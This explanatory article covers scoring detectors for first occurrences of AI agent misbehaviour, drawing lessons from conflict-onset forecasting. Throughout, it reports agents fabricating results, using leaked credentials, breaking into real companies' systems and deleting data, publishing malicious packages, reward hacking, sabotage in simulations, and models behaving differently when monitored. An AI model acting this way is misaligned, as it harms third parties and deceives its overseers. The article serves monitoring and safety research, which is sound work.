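# Detecting the first occurrence of rare AI misbehaviour

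## First occurrences, recurrences and how detectors are scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly work as agents, in which a language model receives a task and then writes code, runs programs and searches the web, sometimes for hours, with little supervision. Occasionally an agent misbehaves, for example by reporting made-up results, tampering with something it should not touch, or collecting passwords it was not given. The companies that build these systems, and the outside groups that test them, use automated detectors to find such cases among a far larger number of harmless ones. A first occurrence is the first time a kind of misbehaviour appears in a particular setting, such as one version of a model or one customer's deployment. Once people know about a behaviour, they can find repetitions of it fairly easily. First occurrences are harder to find, and a detector can score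 very well on the usual measures while missing all of them.

### Misbehaviour as something observable

A detector works from the transcript of one run, which records the prompts and the model's written reasoning, calls to software tools and outputs. The misbehaviour it looks for must therefore be defined in terms of acts.

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception as behaviour that induces false beliefs in someone and leads to outcomes in line with the system's objectives, whether or not the system intended anything. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes a case that fits this definition. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model was asked to find county earnings data. It searched the code-sharing site GitHub for leaked access keys, logged in with one and still got no data. It then supplied nine figures and claimed to have copied them from a chart on the website. Anyone with the transcript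 can check that claim against the log of what the model opened, without a theory of what the model wanted.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that one model may repeat a common misconception simply because its training data made the false sentence likely, while another may choose a false sentence because it will mislead. The behavioural approach defines deception by its effects, so it does not separate these cases well. This is a serious gap for someone who wants to explain the model's behaviour, but for someone who runs a detector it mostly means extra alerts on honest mistakes.

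Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on its model Claude Opus 4.6 defines sabotage as a model with powerful access inside an organisation using that access to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The tampering can leave traces in a transcript, but nobody can determine the risk of catastrophe from one. In simulations that Anthropic published in July 2026, agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream.

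The *Sabotage Risk Report* also contains a checklist for power-seeking, which Anthropic used to grade its training tasks. The checklist covers acquiring resources, gaining influence or control, and avoiding shutdown. Claude Mythos 5 did something like this during a hacking exercise in 2026. According to Anthropic's alignment assessment from that September, the model needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the exercise, but the attempt still counts as power-seeking under a definition based on observable behaviour.

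Some of developers' concerns fall outside any such definition. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, treats misalignment as a hidden property of a model's computation that "need not be observable". A model that schemes and then gives a harmless answer is misaligned in this sense, but a detector that monitors only acts will miss it.

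### Monitors and evaluations

An evaluation is a test of a model in a constructed setting, usually run before release. The tester chooses the scenario, can repeat it many times, and knows beforehand what failure would look like. A monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that reads what an AI system does in use and raises alerts. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), by Yang, Hu and colleagues, a monitor reads a task and another model's work on it, then judges whether the work contains misbehaviour. Many monitors read transcripts after the fact, but others act during the run. For example, the classifier in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blocks an attempt to break out of a test environment before the action executes, ends the task and alerts a human.

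Evaluations test only the situations that somebody thought to construct. Monitoring can also cover situations nobody anticipated, though by then the system is acting for real. A system can also act for real during an evaluation. Anthropic's September assessment concerns four incidents in which Claude models got into real third-party systems during evaluations. Those evaluations measured whether Claude could solve a hacking exercise, not whether it would attack a real company in the process. Anthropic wrote afterwards that its earlier work on monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

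### One table, six measures

Suppose a detector monitors 20 deployments of an AI system for 50 weeks each, or 1,000 deployment-weeks. For each deployment-week, it either raises an alert or does not. A later investigation establishes which of those weeks involved misbehaviour.

| | Misbehaviour | No misbehaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No alert | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

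The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of weeks with misbehaviour (100 of 1,000, or 10%). Recall is the share of real occurrences that the detector flags (90 of 100 in the first column, or 90%). Precision is the share of alerts that are real (90 of 100 in the first row, also 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless weeks that the detector flags (10 of 900, or about 1.1%). Accuracy is the share of all weeks that the detector gets right (98%). Yang and colleagues call the false-positive rate the "false alarm rate" and use "miss rate" for one minus recall.

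Precision depends on the base rate in a way that recall and the false-positive rate do not:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Half of the 3,010 samples in *AutoMonitor-Bench* contain misbehaviour. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would have 90% precision on them. On 10,000 transcripts of which 100 contain misbehaviour, the same monitor would raise 90 correct alerts and 990 false ones, a precision of about 8%.

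Most detectors produce a score and raise an alert when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless ones. Similarly, among the 22 language models that Yang and colleagues compared as monitors, those with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (a correlation of −0.54). The precision a detector needs depends on how much harm a false alarm does. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculates the required precision for a monitor that interrupts a model's reasoning and makes it reconsider a step. In the most forgiving case, the final answers would still improve even if more than 70% of the monitor's flags were wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that often spoiled correct work after an interruption, at least 56% of the flags had to be right for the answers to improve.

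AUC (area under the curve) evaluates a detector's scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad week gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector in the table has only two scores, alert and no alert. In 89% of such pairs only the bad week has an alert, and nearly all the other pairs tie, so the AUC is 0.94.

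### A good score with no first occurrences in it

The detector behind the table never reads a transcript. It follows one rule: flag the week after a bad week.

An onset is the first occurrence of a behaviour in a stated unit after a stated period without it. Here the unit is a deployment and the clean period is one week, but other choices would change the count. A recurrence is any later occurrence of the same behaviour in the same unit. Persistence is the tendency of a state to continue or return, which makes past occurrences the best predictor of future ones.

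In the example, ten of the deployments each go through one spell of misbehaviour, lasting ten weeks on average. The first week of each spell is an onset, which gives 10 onsets and 90 recurrences. The rule raises an alert after each of the 100 bad weeks. Ninety of these alerts are correct, and the other ten are false because they fall in the first harmless week after a spell. The ten bad weeks the rule misses are the onsets. More data would not help it catch them, because an onset by definition follows a clean week and the rule raises alerts only after bad ones.

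If we keep only the 900 weeks in which the rule raises no alert, 10 onsets remain, so the base rate falls to 1.1%, a ninth of what it was. The rule's recall is zero, and its AUC is 0.5 because every week has the same score.

Now suppose an engineer adds a second detector, which catches all ten onsets and raises 40 further false alarms. Overall recall rises to 100%, but precision drops from 90% to 67% and accuracy from 98% to 95%, and only one in five of the new alerts is real. A buyer who compared the two systems on accuracy or precision would choose the one that never catches a first occurrence. The rule is therefore useful as a persistence baseline, because a detector's score means little without knowing how far it exceeds the rule's score and how well the detector does on onsets alone. Conflict forecasters met this problem first. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*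 (Mueller and Rauh, 2022) studied outbreaks in previously peaceful countries.

A real monitor can also rely on past cases, though less obviously than the rule does, through the kinds of misbehaviour in its training data. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model on examples of insecure code, its miss rate on new examples of the same kind fell from 59% to zero. On coding tasks where the misbehaviour was gaming the specification (satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose), the same monitor missed 86% of cases, a failure that a test limited to familiar kinds of misbehaviour would not have revealed.

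Researchers who study reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a loophole without doing the task, also use the word "onset", but for a point by which the behaviour may already have occurred many times. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, define it as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled runs hack. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the earliest step at which the gap between two reward measures and the frequency of the shortcut both pass set levels.

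### Why ten weeks in a thousand matter

A detector that misses the onsets but finds the recurrences, which are nine-tenths of the bad weeks, has some value because it shows where harm is continuing. But the rule works only if somebody has already discovered the first bad week by other means, and that can take a long time. Anthropic found one of its four incidents in August 2026, but the run dated from January. Until the discovery, the rule would have had no known bad week to work from. If the operators had noticed and stopped each spell in its first week, the recurrences, 90 of the 100 bad weeks, would never have happened.

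Some first acts also cannot be undone. In one of the 2026 incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. The *Sabotage Risk Report* describes a far worse possibility, in which a model might conclude that it must not get caught and so do nothing, or nothing noticeable, for many months. Its good record up to then would be no evidence of safety. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that models of early 2026 had reached that point without intermediate failures that revealed it. The later incidents lend this some support, because Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier models. Even so, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release testing "did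 not anticipate" the incidents.

Recurrences, by contrast, happen when people are already looking for them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts. After the fourth incident came to light, it searched roughly 481 million and found nothing else as severe. It also added evaluations for these particular behaviours and put live monitors in place. A repeat of the same incident would now have to get past all of these checks, whereas the next unfamiliar behaviour would not, so another detector for the known incident adds rather little.

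Early detection matters most when a behaviour can spread. Deng and colleagues found that a model which seldom hacks at the start of training may discover a loophole and then use it more and more, because each success earns a reward. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed early signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview. It discarded three days of training, returned to a saved version from before the model had learned the behaviour, and changed the training tasks. It had detected reward hacking in an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, only late in training. Agents can also pass a behaviour to one another. *Deviant Machines* describes an experiment in which one Claude agent declined to invent new misalignment techniques, and later agents that shared its notebook also declined. The metrics looked normal, and people noticed three days later.

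The questions are whether a detector can catch first occurrences, how many false alarms it would raise, and how anyone would know. The last is hard to answer because recall is the share of all real occurrences that a detector catches, and that total includes occurrences nobody has found. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a group that tests AI systems independently, leaves out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour and relies mostly on what companies have made public. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that the companies did not report or did not catch.

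## The record of conflict forecasting on onsets

Conflict forecasters can usually count the onsets they missed, because researchers record the deaths from a war whether or not anyone predicted it. The number of real onsets is therefore clear enough to calculate recall. Forecasters have also tested their methods on data from after the training period, and in some cases committed to forecasts before anyone knew the outcome.

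### Four variables and a two-year lead

The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics with funding from the US Central Intelligence Agency, built one of the best-known models. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes the model, which was meant to predict three kinds of event two years ahead: civil wars, mass killings by the state, and sudden losses of democracy or central authority. The paper counts 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003 in about 7,500 country-years (one country for one year), a base rate of 1.9%.

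Because onsets were rare, they borrowed the case-control design from medicine, which compares people who have an uncommon disease with similar people who do not. For each onset, they drew three stable countries from the same region and year. If a country in sub-Saharan Africa became unstable in 1969, they picked three others in the region that had stayed stable from at least 1965 to 1971, and compared all four as they were in 1967. This gave them 117 onsets with usable data and 351 controls.

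The final model uses four variables: the type of political regime, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring states have major armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates heavily against a minority. Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability were more than 30 times higher in partial democracies with factionalism (uncompromising competition between polarised blocs) than in full autocracies. Many other variables added nothing useful, and neural networks did not do substantially better.

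With the threshold set so that the two error rates were about equal, the model correctly classified 80.3% of the onsets and 81.8% of the controls. The headline claim of "over 80% accuracy" comes from these figures. But onsets made up one in four cases in this sample, compared with about one in fifty in the world, so precision would be lower in practice than the sample's figure of about 60%.

Goldstone and colleagues also ran a more realistic test. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they re-estimated the model on earlier data, ranked every eligible country by risk, and treated the top fifth as alerts. The model flagged 18 of the 21 onsets in the 1,246 country-years, a recall of 86%. It also flagged 233 country-years without an onset, so the false-positive rate was 19% and only 7% of alerts were correct. Forecasting stability for every country-year would have missed all 21 onsets but been right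 98% of the time, compared with 81% for the model.

Some of those 233 false alarms were probably just early, because an alert counted as correct only if the onset came exactly two years later. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth of risk become unstable within five years. The test also slightly favoured the model, because they had chosen its four variables using data that ran to 2003, even though they re-estimated the coefficients year by year. However, four of the 21 onsets were not in those data, and the model flagged three of them.

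Goldstone and colleagues merged two events in a country into one episode if less than five years separated them, so a relapse counted as a new onset only after a longer gap. This removes the quick relapses, which are the easiest to predict, but slower ones remain. The 21 onsets include Cambodia, Ethiopia and Haiti, each within eight years of an earlier episode. The merging may also help explain why they found no evidence that earlier instability raised the risk of a new episode, while later work on shorter gaps found a very large effect.

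A later re-examination found that the model's accuracy fell significantly after 2004, according to a summary by PoliSciData, which publishes teaching materials on political analysis. The Arab uprisings account for only part of the decline, and the causes of instability also seem to have changed.

### When past conflict stops helping

Mueller and Rauh used months instead of years and separated the onsets that are easy to predict from the hard ones. They counted an onset whenever a country had at least one death from armed conflict after a month without any, and they dropped the later months of each spell of conflict. By this definition, their data contain 2,112 onsets, in 3.8% of the country-months at risk.

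The risk of a conflict onset depends heavily on how long a country has been quiet. Just after violence stops, the chance of a new onset is close to 40% a month. It falls to about 0.5% after two years and 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of onsets come within two years of the previous conflict, so a dataset of onsets that requires only one month without violence beforehand consists mostly of relapses. Mueller and Rauh call predicting violence after ten quiet years the "hard problem".

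Mueller and Rauh's forecast combines two kinds of information. The first is conflict history, measured as the number of months since the last conflict death, since the last month with at least 50 deaths, and since the last month with at least 500. The second is more than 4 million news articles on about 190 countries, mostly from BBC Monitor, a service that translates local media. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, reduced the articles to 30 topics such as terrorism, trade and elections. For each country and month, they calculated the share of coverage on each topic, along with a running total that gives older months less weight.

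They fed these numbers to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. They forecast each month from February 2005 to August 2020 using only articles and conflicts from before it, then added that month's data and re-estimated both the topics and the forest. The AUCs below come from these forecasts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

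| Information used | All onsets | Onsets after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 (0.91–0.93) | 0.53 (0.44–0.63) |
| News text | 0.84 (0.83–0.85) | 0.79 (0.72–0.86) |
| Both | 0.92 (0.91–0.93) | 0.79 (0.71–0.86) |

Over all onsets, the news seems to add nothing to a forecast based on three numbers about past violence. After ten quiet years, those three numbers are barely better than guessing, and all the forecasting power comes from the news. News text begins to forecast better than the history of violence about 30 months after the last conflict. The intervals in the right-hand column are wide because few onsets follow ten quiet years, so 0.79 is a rough figure, but the gap between text and history is too large to be due to chance in the sample.

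A longer forecasting window makes the overall score even more misleading. When Mueller and Rauh predicted onsets within the next year instead of the next month, the AUC of the combined model rose from 0.92 to 0.96 on all cases but fell from 0.79 to 0.71 on the hard ones.

### Why news text still worked

In the month before a hard onset, newspapers wrote almost twice as much about terrorism as in peaceful months. But other topics became rarer before violence, including economics, trade, transport and international relations, and a list of alarming words would have missed this decline. As a country recovers from a war, stories about business and finance return, so the forest can lower its risk estimate and avoid some false alarms.

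Splits near the top of a tree tend to use the time since the last conflict, which separates out the countries with recent violence. Lower splits use the news topics, because conflict history adds little further information there. The same topic can therefore affect the forecast differently in a country that has been at peace for decades and in one that recently signed a ceasefire.

Methods that combined text and conflict history less flexibly did worse on hard cases than they did with text alone. A neural network using only text had an AUC of 0.82 on all onsets and 0.75 on the hard ones. Adding conflict history raised the overall AUC to 0.87 but lowered the hard-case AUC to 0.54. With a form of logistic regression, the same addition raised the overall AUC from 0.82 to 0.91 and lowered the hard-case AUC from 0.74 to 0.64. Anyone comparing only the overall scores would have adopted the change.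 This is perhaps the study's most useful result for someone building an AI monitor, because a record of past misbehaviour is an obvious thing to add to a detector.

Conflict history becomes useful again when the target is severe violence. Mueller and Rauh also predicted months with at least 50 deaths in countries that had gone ten years without one. Conflict history alone, now including the current number of deaths, reached an AUC of 0.83. Large outbreaks often follow small ones, so low-level violence can be a warning even in a country with no recent severe violence.

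Some onsets came without usable warning. Nine occurred in the 10,000 country-months that the model rated safest, and Mueller and Rauh found no clear features that these nine had in common.

### What the alerts were worth

*Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, a column by Mueller and Rauh (2016), gives the figures needed to estimate how many warnings a government would receive for each war, which an AUC does not show. An earlier version of their news model predicted civil wars, defined as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths, one year ahead. It had a recall of almost 90% at a false-positive rate of 20%, and civil wars began in roughly 2% of country-years.

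In 1,000 country-years there would be 20 onsets, and the model would flag 18 of them. It would also flag 196 of the 980 country-years without an onset. That makes 214 alerts, of which about 8% are correct, or one in twelve. (The column describes the false-positive rate as the share of warnings that do not materialise. That would imply 80% precision, and its own figure of 12 warnings per real onset shows that it means the usual definition.)

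Even this result is not for clean onsets, because one of the model's inputs was whether the country already had a smaller armed conflict. The table compares this model with the task force's. The last row is hypothetical and applies the same recall and false-positive rate to the 0.2% monthly risk that remains after ten quiet years.

| Forecast | Base rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
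|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstone and colleagues, matched sample | 25% | 80% | 18% | 60% |
| Goldstone and colleagues, all eligible countries, 1995–2004 | 1.7% | 86% | 19% | 7% |
| Mueller and Rauh, civil war | 2% | 90% | 20% | 8% |
| Same detector at the rate after ten quiet years | 0.2% | 90% | 20% | 0.9% |

The recall and false-positive rate in the last row are optimistic. Even a detector with only two possible scores would have an AUC of 0.85 at those rates, while the news model's AUC on the hard cases was 0.79.

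Whether one correct alert in twelve is good enough depends on what an alert costs, and Mueller and Rauh later built a cost model to work that out. The 2016 column makes a simpler comparison. With a higher threshold, a forecaster could reduce the number of interventions to about five for each war prevented. Waiting until a war had started, and then predicting that it would continue, would reduce the number only to three. Mueller and Rauh doubt that this gain justifies waiting, because stopping a war is much harder than preventing one.

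### Competing against "no change"

In 2020 the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), a forecasting project with researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), held a competition to draw the field's attention to changes in violence. According to *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022), existing systems had become good at predicting where conflict would be present, largely because conflict recurs, but were still poor at predicting sudden escalations and lulls. Fifteen teams forecast the change in monthly deaths across Africa from October 2020 to March 2021, before those months had happened.

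The simplest baseline was a persistence rule, which always predicts no change and so can never predict an outbreak. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that it still beat most of the models on common metrics, and that these models tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places.

The scoring explains much of this. The competition measured change on a logarithmic scale, so a first death in a peaceful country counts as 0.69, about the same as a doubling of deaths in a large war. If 1,000 peaceful country-months include two in which one person dies, the no-change rule misses both, for a total absolute error of 1.39. A forecaster who predicts both exactly, but also predicts a death in three others where none occurs, has a total error of 2.08 and loses. On this measure, a yes-or-no forecaster beats the rule only if more than half of the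 alarms are correct, and none of the realistic tests above came near that. Losing to the no-change rule is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot predict onsets. An average over mostly peaceful places is probably the wrong way to test that ability.

Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022), who organised the competition, give a more favourable account in a blog post. They write that the models could predict changes better than a baseline, and that a combination of all the entries did significantly better than the average entry. Both accounts can be true, because the competition used several metrics and also had a random-forest benchmark. Vesco and colleagues still expect a limit to how well models can perform, because conflict is inherently uncertain.

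For the next competition, the organisers asked for probability distributions instead of single numbers. Hegre and colleagues give the example of a forecast with a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none. Its average is 1.2 deaths, the same as that of a forecast with an 80% chance of one death and a 20% chance of two, but only the first is a warning of a possible war. Two of the 13 teams submitted models that relied entirely on each country's past deaths, and both teams acknowledged in their descriptions that such models cannot predict a break with the past.

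The forecasts covered July 2024 to June 2025. In February 2025, PRIO reported that the organisers' own benchmark, Conflictology, led the interim rankings for countries and for smaller areas. Each ranking covered all places together, so it does not show which entry was best at forecasting onsets.

More recent work still depends on conflict history. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes past violence nearby in time and space as consistently the strongest predictor, and tries to extract more from it. Other studies test something easier than predicting a first onset. *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) excludes countries that were at peace in more than 99% of months or had fewer than five months that were not peaceful, which leaves 86 of 191 countries. This exclusion is sensible for studying how conflicts develop, but it removes most of the places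 where a first onset could occur.

*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) tests whether language models can predict that deaths over the next two weeks will exceed the recent level by more than 30%. That happened in 21% of the 310 test cases. At that base rate, a detector with 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate would have a precision of 54%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision for civil war onsets would be 8%, because they are rarer.

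### Close calls

Many false alarms come from real crises that stop short of war. In August 2014, shots were fired in Lesotho during what observers described as a coup attempt, and Mueller and Rauh's risk estimate rose and stayed high for a long time. The conflict data record no onset, so these months count as false positives. The estimate also stayed above the alert threshold for long periods in Tunisia and Cameroon, but violence eventually broke out in both countries. The model did not predict the August 2020 onset in Belarus.

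Wannefors, Frank and Schincariol (2026), in *The Straw that Broke the Camel's Back*, argue that forecasters have neglected the difference between such close calls and true onsets. To predict onsets a year ahead, they match a country's recent pattern of low-level violence to similar patterns in the historical record and check whether those led to armed conflict. In preliminary results, the method separated patterns that consistently led to conflict from patterns that stayed at a low level, and this improved the prediction of true onsets. Their conference abstract gives no figures, so it is unclear how large the improvement was.

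Stable countries are easy to dismiss, so a detector gains little precision by ranking them even lower. Most of its false alarms come from hard negatives, the machine-learning term for cases that closely resemble real ones. For an AI monitor, one example is an agent that finds a password, considers using it and then asks for permission. A test set without such cases would make the monitor look more precise than it is.

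### How far the comparison with AI holds

The pattern in conflict forecasting also appears in the invented example of 20 AI deployments, where a rule based on past misbehaviour had an AUC of 0.94 overall but 0.5 once only the onsets remained. For real countries, the AUC of a forecast based on conflict history fell from 0.92 to 0.53. An AI monitor won't necessarily have these exact AUCs, but the drop is a good reason to score it separately on cases without a history.

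AI monitors have an advantage over conflict forecasters because they can read the act itself. A forecaster has to raise the alert one month or two years before the event, from indirect signs. When an agent invents nine figures and claims to have copied them from a chart, the evidence is already in the transcript. AI monitoring is therefore not limited to a precision of 7% or 8%. However, Goldstone and colleagues knew how many onsets they had missed and could report catching 18 of 21, while an AI developer often knows only about the cases it caught.

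Developers can also run experiments that conflict researchers cannot. Nobody can rerun July 2020 in Belarus, but a developer can often restart a saved run from the same point, change one instruction and see whether the misbehaviour disappears, or sample the same prompt a million times. If a behaviour occurs in 0.2% of runs, a million runs will contain about 2,000 examples, nearly as many as all the onsets in Mueller and Rauh's data. These examples would all come from one situation, though, so the developer would learn little from them about situations that nobody thought to construct. Replays are also less faithful when the original run involved live websites or other people.

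AI monitors also need far lower false-positive rates than any conflict forecaster has had to reach, because they screen many more cases. With 100 quiet countries and a false-positive rate of 20%, analysts have about 20 false alarms a month to read, which is tedious but possible. At the same rate, the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched after its fourth incident would have produced about 96 million false alarms.

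Time is the weakest part of the analogy. Countries last for decades, so ten quiet years can serve as a clean period. AI models change within months, and the 2026 incidents and risk reports alone involve Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. A new version may or may not keep its predecessor's behaviour, so it is unclear how much of the old record still applies. The task force's model lost accuracy over years as the causes of instability shifted, and a monitor could face a comparable shift at every release. Mueller and Rauh always test on later data, and the direct equivalent here is to build the monitor on older model versions and test it on a newer one.

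Monitoring may also change what happens. Mueller and Rauh assume that conflict risk does not respond to their forecasts, but they warn that a published forecast could change what local or foreign actors believe and so become self-fulfilling or self-defeating. Monitoring can affect an AI model more directly. A capable model may detect that it is being monitored and behave differently, and if developers train a model on a monitor's alerts, it may learn to avoid triggering alerts without giving up the behaviour. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence about a model than ten years without conflict are about a country.

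## Deciding what counts as a first occurrence

A team has to label first occurrences before it can count them, and nearly every labelling choice changes the detector's score. The team should make these choices before it sees how the detector performs, because it is easy to find a definition that makes the detector look better.

### Choosing the unit

Suppose a company runs an AI agent in three deployments (billing, customer support and research) and replaces version 1 of the model with version 2 in week 10. The log starts on the agent's first day. Investigators find ten acts of misbehaviour. In some, the agent invented a figure, and in the others it used a password that nobody had given it.

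| Event | Week | Run | Version | Deployment | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 1 | Billing | Invents a figure |
| 2 | 1 | A | 1 | Billing | Invents a figure |
| 3 | 3 | B | 1 | Billing | Invents a figure |
| 4 | 4 | C | 1 | Support | Invents a figure |
| 5 | 6 | D | 1 | Support | Uses a password |
| 6 | 6 | D | 1 | Support | Uses a password |
| 7 | 12 | E | 2 | Billing | Invents a figure |
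| 8 | 13 | F | 2 | Research | Invents a figure |
| 9 | 14 | G | 2 | Research | Uses a password |
| 10 | 22 | H | 2 | Support | Uses a password |

If an onset is the first act of its kind in the unit's whole history, the log contains anything from two to eight onsets.

| Unit | Events that are onsets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8 |
| Deployment | 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 | 5 |
| Model version | 1, 5, 7, 9 | 4 |
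| Any model | 1, 5 | 2 |

The right unit depends on what the detector is for. A monitor that can stop a run needs to catch the first act in that run, because stopping run A at event 1 prevents event 2. Event 7 is not new to the billing manager, but it is the first invented figure from version 2, which matters to the people who decided to release that version. When people call a behaviour unprecedented, they usually mean the first act by any model. But two such cases are too few to measure recall, and "any model" covers only the models whose records somebody has searched.

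Conflict researchers have the same problem. The *UCDP Onset Dataset Codebook* (Öberg, Dale and Yilmaz, 2024) describes three ways the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts the onsets of civil conflicts. One compares each conflict only with its own history, so a second rebellion in a country already at war counts as an onset. Another compares it with all civil conflict in the country, so the second rebellion doesn't count. The third counts the second rebellion as an onset but uses the whole country's record to judge whether fighting has restarted.

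The count also depends on how broadly the labellers define a kind of behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts fairly minor incidents into four categories. One is working around a restriction to reach data that requires a token or a fee, and another is using URL shorteners to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Someone who regarded both as evading access limits would count three first occurrences instead of four. Narrow definitions that describe specific acts are safer, because labellers are more likely to agree on them and can merge categories later.

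### The clean period

In the invented log, event 3 follows one clean week in billing, event 7 follows eight, and event 10 follows 15 clean weeks in support. If the required clean period is short, all three relapses count as onsets. The table shows how this affects a persistence baseline with a long memory, which flags every deployment where the same behaviour has occurred before.

| Clean period | Onsets | Onsets the baseline catches | Onset recall |
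|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 4 weeks | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 12 weeks | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Whole log | 5 | 0 | 0% |

Every row uses the same baseline and the same events. A vendor who reported the first row could claim that a rule unable to anticipate anything new catches more than a third of first occurrences.

Mueller and Rauh found the same effect in real data when they scored the same forecasts repeatedly, each time excluding onsets within a longer window after the previous conflict. The AUC fell for all their models as the window grew, and most for the model that used only conflict history. An AI developer could also plot AUC against window length, which would be more informative than a score at one clean period.

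Even for wars, there is no standard length for the quiet period required before a new onset. Öberg and colleagues record restarts after 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 years of inactivity, and PRIO's *Onset and Duration of Intrastate Conflict* offers cut-offs of two, five and eight years so that researchers can check whether their results depend on the choice. Zakotianskyi's master's thesis, *Beyond Closed Doors* (2025), follows later definitions from Mueller and Rauh's forecasting project and requires five quiet years for a "hard" onset instead of ten. Scores on hard onsets in the two works are therefore not directly comparable.

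For an AI system, a sensible starting point is to plot how often a behaviour returns against the time since it last occurred, and to set the clean period at the point where the curve flattens. Runs are probably a better unit for that time than weeks, because a deployment that handled only three tasks in a clean month had almost no opportunity to misbehave.

New units also need a convention. When a country has no earlier conflict on record, UCDP enters 1815 as the year of the previous one, so its first conflict counts as an onset whatever clean period is used. The same convention works for an AI deployment if the log goes back to the first day. If logging started later, an act in the first week of logging could be a repeat, so the team should leave out events until the log covers one full clean period.

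### The severity cut-off

A severity cut-off can make a period look clean even though milder events continued through it. UCDP treats a conflict as active only in years with at least 25 battle deaths, so under its rules for dating the end of conflicts, a war with 30 deaths in one year, 20 in the next and 30 in the third ends and then starts again. PRIO's Conflict Recurrence Database drops the threshold and counts a conflict as ended only after a full calendar year without any violent event, so it would treat the same war as continuous.

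An AI team can use two cut-offs. An act must reach the higher one to count as an onset, but any act above the lower one interrupts the clean period. With only the higher cut-off, a deployment where the agent tries a stolen password every week and fails would look clean until the week it succeeds.

If the higher cut-off is set too high, there are no cases to score. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation reached the highest level. Recall at that level is therefore undefined, not 100%.

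For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs collected more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X, scored reports of possible scheming out of nine, and kept those that scored at least five. After merging reports of the same event, they had 698 incidents. Any such cut-off is partly arbitrary, so it helps to publish the counts for cut-offs one point higher and lower too. Using an outside scale also makes it harder to move the cut-off after seeing the scores. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of that summer's incidents at Level 2 of its scale for loss of control.

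### Onset or escalation

Many serious acts of misbehaviour follow milder ones of the same kind. Anthropic's September assessment attributes the break-ins during its hacking evaluations to recklessness and biased reasoning, and describes them as more severe instances of known failings, not "categorically new failure modes". Anthropic had already reported that Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to running processes to search for user credentials. It had also seen Claude Fable 5 rationalise price-fixing in a business exercise after calling it unethical.

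The argument for calling the break-ins an escalation is that there had already been a warning. If a detector flags every model with a record of minor recklessness and one of them later does something terrible, the detector has relied on reckless models staying reckless, and it should not get credit for anticipating something new. The conflict data support this view, since large outbreaks often follow small ones.

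However, the warning did not help much in practice, since Anthropic still failed to anticipate the break-ins in its pre-release tests. Searching for credentials on a test machine also calls for a different response from breaking in at a stranger's company. And "recklessness" is so broad that almost any harmful act by an AI agent has a milder precedent, so if such precedents ruled out an onset, hardly any act would count as one.

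Conflict researchers often treat the two questions separately. The conflict scholar Steve Miller explains that they study which pairs of states begin a confrontation, then which confrontations become severe, and that some model both steps together. An AI team can likewise separate the two questions and report escalations in their own row of the results.

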